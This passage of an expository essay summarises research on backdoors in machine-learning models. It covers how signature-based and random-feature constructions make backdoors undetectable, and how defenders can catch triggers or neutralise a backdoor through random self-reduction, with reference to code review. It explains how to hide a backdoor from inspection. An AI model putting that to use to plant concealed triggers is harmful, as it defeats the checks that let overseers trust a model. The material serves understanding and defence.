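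Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this may not be enough. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which also protect software updates. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can use a public key to check one. The attacker treats certain details of an input $x$, such as the faintest differences in an image's colours, as a message $m(x)$ and a signature $\sigma(x)$. The backdoored model is

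$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma(x)\text{ is a valid signature of } m(x)\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can activate the backdoor by making small changes to almost any input. For anyone else, finding an input on which $\tilde f$ and $f$ differ would amount to forging a signature. If the signatures are secure, no feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. The xz backdoor relied on a similar signature check.

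A reviewer who looked inside that model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that transforms its input using many random waves, $\cos(w\cdot x+b)$, and learns only how to combine them. An honest developer draws each list of numbers $w$ at random. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that $w\cdot s$ is always close to an odd multiple of $\pi$ for some small secret pattern $s$. Then

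$$\cos(w\cdot(x+s)+b)\approx-\cos(w\cdot x+b)$$

Adding $s$ to any input reverses every wave, which reverses the verdict. After drawing the numbers, the attacker can do all the training honestly.

Telling the two distributions apart is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it, partly because a solution would also solve well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved this, but if it is true, a reviewer with general cognition would do no better than guessing. No efficient inspection of such a network could certify its worst-case performance either, since a robust network and one that fails on every slightly altered input can look the same.

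These results concern what an attacker could do with particular kinds of model. The second construction covers networks with one layer of random features, which are much simpler than a modern language model.

### When a defender can catch the trigger

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still recognise the trigger when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game. An attacker alters a function so that it gives the wrong answer on one trigger and behaves as before on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and has to say whether the input is the trigger. The defender has a chance because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

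Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million, and 10,000 examples are enough to learn functions of this kind with 99% accuracy. The defender runs the suspect function on 10,000 random inputs and trains a replacement on the outputs. The chance that the backdoor affects any of those inputs is about 1%, so the replacement will usually be correct on the trigger, where the suspect function is wrong. If the defender flags every input on which the two disagree, they will catch the trigger at least 98% of the time, with a false alarm rate of at most about 2%.

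If a kind of function is easy to learn, it is also possible to defend. Some kinds are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small exception usually requires a long series. The defender can flag inputs that lead to an unusually long series of questions.

Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for programs in general. Their proof uses obfuscation strong enough to make any two programs of the same size and behaviour indistinguishable. The positive results may not apply to code review, because a saboteur can choose a convenient trigger instead of a random one.

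### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Rebuilding an email attachment can remove a malicious macro without anyone knowing it was there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do something similar for learned models in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The simplest case is a model $M$ that is supposed to compute a linear function, for which $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. Instead of running the model on $x$, the defender picks a random $r$ and calculates

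$$M(x+r)-M(r)$$

Even if $x$ is a trigger, the model receives only $x+r$ and $r$. In arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, each of these is completely random on its own. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, the result is wrong at most twice in 1,000 attempts, even when the attacker chose $x$. Doing the calculation with three different values of $r$ and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 12 in a million.

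The defender needs to know that the correct answers are close to a linear function, but doesn't have to look inside the model or know anything about the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials and to functions made up mainly of a few simple waves. Whether a pull request is malicious doesn't seem to follow any rule of this kind, and randomly changing a program usually breaks it.
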